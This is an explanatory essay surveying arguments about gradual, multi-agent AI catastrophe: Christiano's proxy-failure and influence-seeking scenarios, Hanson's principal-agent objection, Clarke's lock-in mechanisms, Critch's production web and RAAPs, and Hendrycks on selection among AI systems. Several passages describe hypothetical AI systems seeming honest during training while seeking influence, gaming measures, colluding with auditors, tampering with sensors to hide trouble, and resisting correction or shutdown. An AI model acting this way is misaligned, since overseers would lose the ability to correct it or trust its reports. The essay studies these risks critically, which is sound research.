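The loss in that calculation is modest because the attributes cannot fall below zero. The theorem's "arbitrarily badly off" result depends on how far the neglected attribute can fall, and some things people care about can fall much further than others. The theorem also doesn't cover how long the damage takes. It concerns one person and one robot that never stops, with no competitors. It therefore supports Christiano's claim that proxies diverge from what they are meant to measure, but it doesn't establish whether a whole society would fail to repair them.

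Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two fixes. If the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, any improvement on a suitable proxy also makes the person better off. This is hard to arrange because the list of things to leave alone is long and mostly unknown. Alternatively, the person can keep changing the proxy. She gives the robot whichever attributes currently matter most to her, relative to the resources they use, and updates the list before that ranking changes. In the invented case above, she would ask for *m* until it reached 50 and then stop.

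Updating the proxy works only under certain conditions. The robot must not waste resources. If it did, it could destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the only safe instruction would be to switch off at once. It also must not change the world faster than the person can react, or interfere with her ability to change its goal. Christiano describes a society where these last two conditions fail. The systems become too fast and complicated for people to correct, and millions of optimisers pursuing simple goals eventually oppose attempts to fix them.

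### Influence-seeking patterns in Part II

The failure in Part I can happen without a system that seeks power. A police algorithm can hide complaints simply because fewer complaints earn a better score. Part II adds the influence-seeking pattern, Christiano's term for any behaviour in a model or an organisation that tends to expand its own influence. His examples include living organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth.

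Machine learning tries out enormous numbers of policies (ways of choosing what to do) and keeps those that perform well in training. A policy that sought influence and understood its situation would perform well, because doing so is a good way to gain influence. It would score as highly as a policy that simply does what its designers want, so the designers couldn't use the training score to tell the two apart. If they looked for systems that seem honest and straightforward, the influence-seeking policy's best strategy would be to seem honest and straightforward.

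Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. He worried because many goals lead to influence-seeking, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. He was partly reassured because training changes policies gradually, and might produce roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to improve a policy's score. But if a policy reached that level with an imperfect idea of the goal, a little more influence-seeking might improve its score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. He concluded that influence-seeking was very plausible by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

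At first these systems would provide good services, give sensible advice and earn money for their owners. Occasionally one might fail badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. If people dealt well with every small failure, they might never see a medium-sized one that would serve as a warning. Eventually society would depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then start a chain of failures, and influence-seeking systems would have more to gain from controlling what came afterwards than from continuing to cooperate. People could also lose control quietly, for example if generals gave an order and found that their automated forces ignored it.

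A later reviewer on LessWrong described Part II as a version of Bostrom's story about a system that cooperates until it is strong, with many systems across society in place of one. Christiano saw no clear line between a system that pursues a proxy badly and one that has stopped pursuing it. Still, the two parts require different evidence, and someone who rejects Part II because they doubt that training produces power-seeking systems still has to answer Part I. Christiano also thought the selection described in Part II could happen beyond software, in an economy whose engineers keep adjusting automated companies and retaining whatever works.

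### Objections from past technology

In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a December 2019 LessWrong post, the pseudonymous writer grue_slinky asked why anyone should expect Part I to happen. The post opened with the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for optimisation problems in the late 1940s. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. grue_slinky argued that people try new tools on everything but quickly notice where they fail, and that people did not stop caring about love or justice just because computers are very good at arithmetic and cannot calculate either one.

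Readers replied that Dantzig could ignore the recommendation, whereas a system that acts by itself may do harm before anyone looks at its output, and its mistakes may be subtler than the vinegar in his diet. One reply also limited Part I to a world where AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, for which there is hardly any precedent. This is a fair answer to the diet story, but if the argument applies only to a world unlike any that has existed, successes and failures with today's proxies are weaker evidence for or against it.

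Another objection in the critique was that Part I was not already visible, even though companies had deployed a lot of machine learning by the end of the 2010s. In reply, one respondent cited biased classifiers, reasoning that nobody can measure fairness well enough to train for it. Others mentioned recommendation algorithms. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had claimed that algorithms trained to maximise clicks make users' political views more extreme, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. That would be a clear case of Part I, since the system would be changing people to score better on its measure. But the respondents cited no experiment to support Russell's explanation, and one also relayed a claim by Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, that the company had changed this some time before. The argument about missing evidence also dates from a time when AI had only a minor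 effect on the economy.

The critique's last objection was that machine learning is uneven in many ways, not just in doing better at goals that are easy to measure. It also does better with large datasets than small ones, and in 2019 it seemed weak at reasoning about causes. Anyone could tell a story of disaster about each weakness. A reader replied that he expected deep learning to overcome the other weaknesses, and that difficulty doing what people mean rather than what they measure seemed most likely to remain. This is a forecast, and he admitted that the point about datasets was somewhat convincing. A better reason to single out measurement is that engineers can often collect more data once they know what counts as success, but more data will not help if nobody can tell success from failure.

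### Hanson's principal-agent objection

The economist Robin Hanson had argued for years against sudden-takeoff scenarios, and he thought Christiano's slower version had a different flaw. Economists call someone who delegates a task a principal and the person who does it an agent. An agent who knows things the principal cannot see may earn more than the minimum needed to make the job worth taking. This extra income, which a fully informed principal could avoid paying, is called an agency rent. The principal may also get less of what she wanted.

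Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, accepted that AI agents would cause losses like these, but he expected the losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value people got from the agents' work. Christiano's argument, as Hanson read it, required losses to grow so much faster that people would become disastrously worse off. The academic literature on agency, which included about 234,000 papers on Google Scholar, had not found that smarter agents are worse for their principals, all else equal. Most of its models assume perfectly rational agents and still predict only modest losses. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, where it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer ones. He put the burden of argument on anyone who claimed that AI would be different.

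According to Hanson's own summary of that literature, delegation becomes harder when agents' knowledge and actions are hidden, when the agents are unusual and when they can easily coordinate with each other. His opponents can use this, because many copies of one AI model might coordinate very easily, and their reasoning might be hard to inspect. The comparison with clever human advisers assumes that AIs are no different in these respects. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2013 race model, replied directly to the story of the child. He argued that the economic models assume someone can enforce the contract, and that existing institutions might be unable to enforce one against advanced AI.

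The fullest reply was *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020). Carlier and Davidson searched the literature, consulted economists, and asked Christiano whether his story required extremely high agency rents. He said ordinary rents would be enough. AI systems would gain some wealth and influence from each task, and over time their share could exceed that of humans. People might be richer than before and still lose their say over the future. The harm would come later, from what the systems did with their influence, which principal-agent models do not cover.

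Carlier and Davidson also thought the existing models were a poor guide to advanced AI, because few of them include an agent more intelligent than its principal and their results change easily when the assumptions change. Hanson replied that this is a standard complaint against economic theory that one could make about theory in any field. He also objected that he had never called the literature strong evidence against Christiano and had only said who needed to make the argument.

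The review had said that agents would inevitably extract rents. Wei Dai, a reader, pointed out that if enough agents compete for the work, they may bid their rents down to nothing, which matters for Christiano's answer. The reviewers agreed and changed their wording to say that AI agents could get some rents, which they still expected in practice because competition is rarely perfect. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that delegation must leave people poorer than against the claim that they could lose influence while getting richer, although that depends on whether AI systems keep what they earn, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

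Researchers have since begun to apply principal-agent theory to actual AI agents. A commenter on Hanson's post described a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to an AI supervisor that gives subtasks to other AI agents, each of which sees information the supervisor does not. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines the theory with the common law of agency. This work treats conflicts between AI agents and their principals as a practical problem, but it does not settle whether the losses would grow faster than the benefits.

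### What could make the outcome permanent

Part I does not describe AI systems killing everyone, so the bad measures it describes would be an existential catastrophe only if people could never get rid of them and regain control. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, thought the original post was unclear about this and proposed five mechanisms that could make the loss of control permanent.

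- **Competition.** An actor who gives up a harmful AI system loses ground to those who keep it. A police chief who drops a biased but cheap algorithm may see reported crime rise and his career suffer.
- **Regulatory capture.** People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions on them.
- **Ambiguity.** The available figures look good, because the systems are improving those figures. Critics can point only to a vague sense that something is wrong.
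- **Dependency.** Society comes to need AI as it now needs electricity, and people stop learning the skills that would let them do without it. If most doctors were AI systems, for example, medical schools might close.
- **Opposition.** The systems hide the problem or resist attempts to change them, since a change would lower their scores.

Competition, capture and ambiguity explain why people might delay. Clarke used opposition and dependency to explain how the delay could become permanent. He thought opposition would be much milder if AI consisted of narrow services with limited tasks. A ten-year campaign against complaining would not help a system minimise today's complaints, although the system might still give better protection to people who keep quiet.

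Clarke looked for these mechanisms in history. Fossil-fuel companies had short-term reasons to keep polluting and money to spend on lobbying, while doubts about the science helped delay a response. Some of the damage is physically irreversible. Early farmers may have been less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming communities grew larger and displaced their neighbours, and after some generations the farmers could no longer feed themselves by hunting.

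His closest parallel was the British colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were its only inhabitants. Trade with the British made them richer at first, and a tribe without guns risked destruction by tribes that had them, so each had good reason to trade. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. As the British grew stronger, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war, and by 1872 they had substantial control over the country's future. Rohin Shah found this example surprisingly apt.

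The New Zealand case arguably fits Part II better than Part I, because the British wanted land and power, whereas an algorithm that lowers complaints need not seek either. Clarke also chose cases in which the lock-in happened and left the search for cases in which it didn't to future work. The Montreal Protocol, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had cited, is one such case, because governments acted together despite short-term costs. Clarke called his historical evidence far from decisive and said he could imagine changing his mind completely.

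He was also unsure whether faster AI progress would help. Climate change might have provoked a stronger response if its effects had appeared sooner. Fast progress could likewise make the danger of AI obvious, but it would leave slow institutions less time to act. On balance, he leaned towards thinking faster progress would be worse.

#### How bad the result would be

Clarke described a wide range of possible outcomes. People might slowly die out as AI systems took over their resources, or live long, healthy lives in addictive virtual worlds without any real freedom. They might be better off than today but control only a small part of what humanity could have achieved. Or they might correct the proxies often enough to get most of what they value. Clarke believed that Christiano had in mind a world better than the present one in which human values were only one force among many, but he did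 not see why this was the most likely outcome. One commenter thought this scenario far too mild, because almost any simple goal, pursued by a powerful enough system, would leave no room for people.

Existing institutions already rely on proxies, some bad and some tolerable. US police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and it influences officers' pay and promotion. Clarke, who took his account from a podcast, reported that CompStat helped make cities much safer at first, but that officers later misreported crimes and targeted people who matched the race and age of known offenders. In one year New York's reported crime was down by 80%, but officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. Academic careers depend on publication counts, which also distorts research, but plenty of good research still gets done.

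People eventually discovered the misreporting under CompStat, but Clarke feared that similar misreporting by a machine would be harder to catch. Shah replied that researchers can inspect a machine-learning system more easily than a human brain, so replacing individual officials with AI need not make an institution harder to understand. Clarke agreed that his worry applied mainly to AI that replaced whole institutions. He added that competition might push organisations towards such replacement, because the best way to divide work among AI systems may be nothing like the way a human office divides it.

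### From alignment failure to structural risk

Christiano treated his story as part of the alignment problem, calling its two parts the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". In Part I, institutions use proxies because nobody knows how to train an AI system to pursue the real goal. A technical discovery could make such training possible for every institution, including those with careless leaders. In the example of the five companies that shorten their safety tests, by contrast, the managers already know what would be safer, but competition stops them from doing it.

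Later readers gave more weight to the competition in the story. Because a state that stops using the systems falls behind, its caution alone changes little, which makes the risk at least partly structural by the counterfactual test. Clarke said in a footnote that he was worried Part I could happen even with a satisfactory solution to intent alignment, but he left the question for another time. For example, a perfectly obedient system will still maximise profit if its owner asks for profit, and an owner under pressure from competitors may have little choice about what to ask for. Critch took up this possibility in 2021 and argued about it with Christiano. A survey of AI safety researchers that year treated the two parts of the story as separate scenarios.

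## Robust agent-agnostic processes

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that AI systems could be disastrous for everyone even if each of them did roughly what its owner wanted. In 2020, he and David Krueger, then at the Mila institute in Montreal, wrote about this danger in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They listed 29 directions for technical research and asked how each might reduce the risk of human extinction. They did not argue that extinction was likely.

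### One or many humans, one or many machines

ARCHES treats the use of AI as delegation, in which people want something done and hand the task to one or more AI systems. This let Critch and Krueger avoid the question of whether the systems are agents with goals of their own. They sorted cases by the number of humans, then by the number of systems:

- **Single/single:** one person, or one well-organised institution, delegates to one system, as when a student uses an AI tutor.
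- **Single/multi:** one company runs a warehouse with many different robots.
- **Multi/single:** several governments share one system that monitors a treaty.
- **Multi/multi:** competing banks each run their own trading systems in the same market.

Most technical work on AI safety dealt with the single/single case, in which one person delegates to one AI system. Critch and Krueger understood this focus, since the case is simpler to think about and already hard to solve, but they did not expect it to last. Their multiplicity thesis was that soon after one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, there will be strong incentives for many people and many systems to become involved. They argued that once a laboratory builds a system that serves it well, outsiders will want a share in controlling it. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, perhaps because they never expected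 to succeed and so never discussed it. They can also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories will try to build their own.

Whether anyone needs to prepare for this depends on how well people would coordinate anyway. The Montreal Protocol and the informal community of engineers that governs the internet's protocols are reasons for optimism. A pessimist can cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs run by competing firms interacted and US share prices briefly collapsed. Critch and Krueger also imagined that, ten years on, half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, or the most polluting industries might speed up the most and destroy the environment. They did not claim to know whether the optimist or the pessimist was right, and argued only that it would be wise to work on the problem before the world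 became unstable.

One of their scenarios contained the core of Critch's later argument. In it, companies that run without people appear first in finance, supply chains and manufacturing, and later in mining, oil and forestry. If a group of these companies can supply each other with everything they need, people have nothing left to trade and lose their influence over the companies. The companies' waste and use of resources could then make the Earth uninhabitable for people, who, unlike machines, need a narrow range of air, temperature and food. No single team would have built this economy, so it might be nobody's job to make it safe.

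### A walk to a restaurant

In March 2021 Critch named this kind of pattern in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead and choose the route along the way, and the group still arrives at the restaurant.

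Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be an easier way to keep one member away from the restaurant than persuading that person alone to leave. Critch suspected that some processes that could lead to extinction work the same way. Correcting or shutting down one company's AI would not stop them, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete.

A RAAP need not be harmful. Critch supported Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for a market in solutions for regulating AI, which he saw as an attempt to start a protective RAAP. He also advised against treating RAAPs as agents, because he expected the confusion to outweigh any benefit.

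### The production web

Critch's main example is a story about how an economy could exclude people. Researchers publish an algorithm that can plan and use language, and competing firms turn it into software that advises managers. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated companies close deals faster and increasingly trade with each other. Before long, companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing form a "production web" that can keep itself running with no outside help. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all its workers, who receive generous payouts.

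Goods become very cheap, and people benefit. Each company roughly maximises production, but its actual objectives are encoded in a large network of parameters that nobody can read, which engineers tuned during the early boom. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Antitrust law is little help because it is based on harm to consumers. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

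Critch then told the story again with different details:

- **Management first** is the version above.
- **Engineering first** starts with software that writes code. It replaces engineers, and only later does a company in the web develop software that replaces managers.
- **Banks adapt** has some banks automate themselves to keep up. Regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries do the same or lose influence. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find no way to do it without a civil war.

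All three versions end in extinction. They illustrate an outcome that does not depend on which jobs disappear first or how the banks respond. Critch chose the endings, so the stories cannot be evidence that a real economy would be equally hard to divert.

#### The control loop

Critch thought that a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it going. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating up whenever the room cools, no matter who opened the window. In the production web, the control loop is competition. A company that slows down to keep people in charge loses business to faster ones, so the economy continues to speed up. Someone who has identified the loop can predict that machines will replace people, even without knowing where this will begin.

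Critch thought he was adding the control loop to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work. He considered their structural perspective fairly agent-agnostic, but thought they had not drawn much attention to the loops that make such processes likely to arise and persist. The control loop is a useful addition to the counterfactual test because it would explain why a risk passes the test and give a regulator something to weaken.

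Competitive pressure may be weaker than the story requires. One reader, who assigned the post to everyone they mentored, was still not convinced that companies would always make the most efficient change. Large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers can object to automation. Critch himself cited research on industries where competition had led to races to the top or the middle on safety.

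### Changing the agents or changing the competition

If the production web came about, the disaster could be explained in two ways. The agent-focused explanation would be that many agents each played a significant part and none was mainly responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation would be that competitive pressure to produce gradually excluded people, first from control and then from existence. Critch considered both correct, in the way that chemistry and biology both describe the human body, but they suggest different remedies. The agent-focused remedy is to give every AI system and company a strong preference against marginalising or killing people. The agent-agnostic remedy is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of doing business. Critch wanted both, and admitted that people still had to work out what level would be tolerable.

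An invented calculation illustrates the difference. Automated firms start with 1% of a market, so their odds against human-run firms are 1 to 99. These odds grow by 10% a year. After *t* years they are

1.1^*t* / 99,

and the automated firms have half the market when this equals 1, which happens at *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 years.

| Change at the start | Years until automated firms have half the market | Delay in years |
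|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | |
| Remove half of the automated firms | 55.5 | 7.3 |
| Remove nine in ten of them | 72.5 | 24.3 |
| Halve their growth advantage, to 5% a year | 94.2 | 46.0 |

Removing half the automated firms sets the rest back by about the time it takes their odds to double. Weakening their advantage also slows their growth in every later year. If a new rule removed the advantage entirely, the automated firms would stay at 1%.

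The calculation assumes that the advantage is constant. In Critch's story it would probably grow, because an automated company gains more from its speed when it deals with other automated companies. Removing firms early would then achieve more than the table suggests. Halving a competitive advantage may also be much harder than closing half of a small number of firms.

### The flash war

Critch applied the same idea to war. Two countries each build an AI system that watches the other's weapons, and each promises to retaliate with total destruction if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in another human officers do it because they trust the report and have public orders to act on it, but everyone dies in both. The malfunction is an accident, and more reliable sensors would make it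 less likely, but it is fatal only because the two countries rely on threats of retaliation to deter each other. Critch concluded that the same disaster can be both an accident and the result of a RAAP.

He also told a fast version of the production web story, in which bargaining programs come to dominate the world economy in about a year. He thought computer scientists might find such stories easier to study, because machines make more of the decisions and researchers can specify machine decisions in technical terms.

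### Christiano's objection

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, commented that the software in Critch's stories failed to serve its owners, which was the usual alignment problem. Paul Christiano made the same point in a long exchange with Critch. He asked why a company would maximise production if the AI running it worked for the shareholders. He argued that a company with a loyal AI would automate just as quickly and join the same network of trade, but its profits would go to people. A loyal chief executive would explain the danger to the board. If food and oxygen were running out, loyal machines would work as hard to secure them as they did to build factories.

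Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing this with 0.9999 gives almost nothing, so he thought it unsafe to treat a nearly aligned system as perfectly aligned. He then described how a company might drift. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly so that the board can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them, even though the AI may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board would like all the boards to stop doing this, but they fail to agree, and antitrust law may stand in their way. On this account, the harm comes from the boards' failure to agree, even though the AIs followed their instructions.

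Christiano still called this misalignment. He argued that alignment research is supposed to prevent exactly this kind of system, which keeps its owner satisfied day to day while moving further from what she wants, and does not return her property when she asks for it. Another reader suggested that the two men disagreed about how much effort the meetings would take. If a small team could correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and competition would be the main reason nobody did so. If correcting it took a large share of the effort spent on training it, the technical fault would matter more.

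The original story supports Christiano, because nobody would choose the companies' unreadable objectives on purpose. The account of the boards is a better example of harm from obedient systems, but it works only if carelessness gives some companies a large enough advantage to force the others to follow.

#### How much carelessness pays

Christiano thought they would gain very little. Keeping people safe and comfortable would cost a small part of a rich automated economy's output, so those who paid for it would lose ground very slowly. He gave the example of one person who saves 95% of her income while everyone else saves 99%, and wrote that her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000 times larger. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the fall is nearer a third. On that assumption, firms that saved 99% and began with 1%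 of the market would have to multiply their wealth by about 10⁴⁹ to overtake firms that saved 95%. The invented case above assumes a far larger advantage, 10% a year, and nobody in the exchange had measured the real one.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he was worried about an earlier period, when rival countries or cultures are racing. In his scenario, a faction within one culture favours faster business over human values, too subtly for leaders to meet about it. That culture becomes more productive, and its rival copies the faction's methods to keep up. Because the factions on both sides want the same simple thing, they cooperate with each other better than their cultures do. Christiano asked for a concrete example of this cooperation. He argued that an American company that gave its methods to Chinese competitors for free would do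 worse than one that sold them, so competition ought to eliminate the company that gave them away. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might charge each other less if both benefited, and left the wider confusion for a later post.

Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2013 race model, doubted that governments would let any of this happen. He argued that the United States, its allies and China accounted for more than $54 trillion of the roughly $130 trillion world economy, and already regulated companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, these countries' leaders would learn that they and everyone else were about to die, and there were few enough leaders to strike a bargain. Shulman conceded that they might still knowingly take enormous risks, and that small firms or countries might catch up with the great powers. Critch put the chance that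 two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%.

#### Christiano's own version

Christiano (2021) published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* on 7 April, some months after writing it. Outer alignment is roughly the problem of giving an AI system a training objective that captures what people want. In the story, AI runs factories, investments and defence, and people can no longer understand its plans, so they judge it by results. At first this goes wrong in ways they can fix. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and in a war game the drones let a city fall while making it look safe. People respond with penalties, more cameras and audits of the auditors.

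In the story, the systems learn to keep every sensor from reporting trouble. Eventually machines also build the sensors, run the networks and enforce the rules, and people cannot independently check them. The machines finally take control of the sensors, fill the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who might interfere. For much of this time people could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

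Christiano deliberately made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, placing the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He found the story much less frightening if the change took longer, because people would have time to solve the problems.

Rohin Shah summarised both posts for his newsletter and thought they described much the same plausible failure. In his view, Critch emphasised poor coordination and Christiano emphasised intent alignment, but neither story would remain plausible if people largely solved either problem. Critch agreed, which was an important concession because it means that the production web is not an example of a disaster that would happen even if every AI system were well aligned. The remaining question was which of the two problems people were more likely to neglect.

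#### What researchers should work on

Critch expected technology companies to pay for alignment because they want their systems to follow instructions. He therefore wanted newcomers to study bargaining, fairness, multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several AI systems that affect each other) and computational social choice (algorithms that combine many people's preferences). He was not asking existing alignment researchers to switch topics, and he said he would reconsider if the biggest companies stopped trying to control their systems.

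Christiano pointed out that the companies in Critch's story try to control their systems and fail. He thought alignment research was the easiest way to let people preserve human values with little sacrifice. He also supported work on coordination, but expected more from helping existing people and institutions than from studying how algorithms interact. Shulman added that aligned AI systems could do the multi-agent research themselves once they were clever enough. That would not help with agreements people need to make before such systems exist, which Shulman thought were the more important ones. Shah leaned towards alignment for technical researchers, but he and Critch agreed that which subject a person found interesting mattered more.

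### A classification by accountability

Two years later Critch returned to the production web with Stuart Russell, who had also founded the Berkeley centre. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of risks from AI to whole societies, borrowed a method from safety engineering. An engineer draws a tree of questions that covers every way a machine could fail. Critch and Russell asked whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together and whether they meant to cause it. This gave them six types:

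1. **Diffusion of responsibility:** nobody in particular is mainly responsible for the technology that does the harm.
2. **Bigger than expected:** a technology has far more influence than its makers planned, such as a chatbot whose advice leads whole groups of friends to leave their jobs.
3. **Worse than expected:** a product meant to help on a large scale does harm, such as an email assistant that learns to make people anxious because anxious people use it more.
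4. **Wilful indifference:** the makers do not care enough about the harm to stop.
5. **Criminal weaponisation:** criminals use AI to hurt people.
6. **State weaponisation:** governments do.

Critch and Russell cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the first type and illustrated it with a new story. A free program predicts whether someone will soon be arrested, and employers use it to reject applicants. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same program and arrest more of them. News of these arrests then leads the program to predict still more arrests among them. Courts try to ban it but struggle, because it uses only information that anyone can find or buy.

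The production web also belongs to the first type, and the new version differs in ways that are relevant to Christiano's objection. The companies now pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders. This origin is more believable than a simple drive to produce, although shareholders and the public still would not choose these objectives. The ending is also less certain. People may shut the web down, causing decades of economic disruption and possibly famine, or they may fight the companies, or die before they can organise a defence.

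Critch and Russell compared the web to the fossil-fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate. They wanted governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs. Because the danger could lie in how companies interact, inspecting them one at a time would not be enough, and some institution would have to monitor computing and communications worldwide. Its job would include checking whether people could still shut down the automated economy. They did not settle who should run it, and they thought it would require a new discipline combining control theory, economics, law and political theory. They also warned that rules adopted in only a few places might just determine where harmful algorithms operate.

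A tree like this is good for finding out whom to hold accountable, but it is less useful for judging how much competition contributed. It assigns each harm to a single branch, whereas Critch said in 2021 that a disaster could be both an accident and the result of a RAAP. Competition can also contribute to the other types of harm. A company that ignores the harm its product does may be indifferent, afraid of losing customers to a rival, or both.

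### Industrial dehumanization

By October 2024 Critch was much more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), he put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15%. He gave a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, and die out as a result. He gave a further 50% chance that people would survive the first AGI systems but gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out later, from pollution, exhausted resources or war. He placed 40 percentage points of that second risk (44 in the copy on LessWrong) between 2030 and 2040.

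Critch called the second route industrial dehumanization. Companies automate one industry after another until the automated industries can sustain an economy without people as workers or customers. The production web story of 2021 had the same steps, but nobody in it wanted the outcome. Critch now expected 1% to 10% of people to accept it willingly and to gain power while it happened. He called their attitude successionism, the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity. He believed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already felt this way. He based this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not a survey.

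Successionism helps Critch better explain how obedient machines could cause harm, since they could be obeying people who do not care whether humanity survives. But it also makes the process seem less agent-agnostic, because much depends on what a minority believes. The two ideas are compatible if it hardly matters which people belong to that minority. If automation pays well enough, a few willing owners in any country could start the process, and the control loop would keep it going. If automation pays as little as Christiano thought, those owners would remain few, and governments could restrain them.

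The probabilities are Critch's personal forecasts, not outputs of a model. Three years earlier he had given only a lower bound of 10% for a similar slow race to extinction. One reader of the Alignment Forum copy argued that a quick extinction would probably come first, because technology capable of replacing every industry would also make it easy to kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose. Critch thought that if everyone were dead by 2035, loss of control would be a more likely cause than successionism.

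Critch's remedy was to protect industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. Companies in these industries have a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive, and he hoped they would earn enough from AI to keep up with the rest of the economy. He compared the aim to regulatory capture, with humanity as the special interest group. He was also acting on the idea. Since spring 2022 he has run Encultured AI, which now does business as HealthcareAgents, according to Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch* page.

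The same reader could not see how favouring these industries would work in practice. A hospital company needs patients who can pay, or a government that pays for them. If people have already lost their income to machines, the company has a reason to keep them alive only while they have savings, property or political power. Critch's plan therefore depends on people keeping some of the economic influence that industrial dehumanization would take from them. A company that followed the profits could also find it easier to switch to serving machines.

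## Evolutionary and accumulative accounts of AI risk

Christiano and Critch made their case mostly through stories posted on forums. In 2023 and 2024, three writers tried to support similar worries with theories from older fields. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, used evolutionary biology. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Kyle Kilian of the Transformative Futures Institute both drew on the study of complex systems. The three papers differ a good deal in how much they use these theories to offer testable causal explanations and how much they only give new names to known cases.

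### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it usually favors selfish systems. He calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Software that replaces an office's staff is selfish in this sense even if it has no concept of a person.

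The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions under which natural selection occurs, and none of them mentions genes. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ. Armies, companies and private users want different things from AI and adapt systems to suit themselves, so he expects many kinds of agent.
- **Retention.** Each generation resembles the one before. Developers copy and modify earlier systems, and even a model they train from scratch inherits successful architectures and datasets.
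- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others. Usefulness helps a system spread, but so does merely looking useful, or being hard to switch off.

In his main story, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, and less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught. Agents given the second instruction have more options, so they usually perform better, and competitors copy the instruction.

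Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average, its usual form is

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄.

The first term is selection, which spreads a trait if individuals that have it leave more copies. The second is change during copying, which is zero if the copies are faithful. In an invented example, half of all agents have the weak instruction (*z* = 1) and half have the strict one (*z* = 0), and companies make 1.2 copies of each weakly constrained agent for every copy of a strictly constrained one. Dividing the covariance, 0.05, by the average number of copies, 1.1, shows that the share of weakly constrained agents rises by about 4.5 percentage points, to 54.5%. After ten generations it is 86%. Hendrycks thinks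 AI systems could eventually pass through many generations in minutes.

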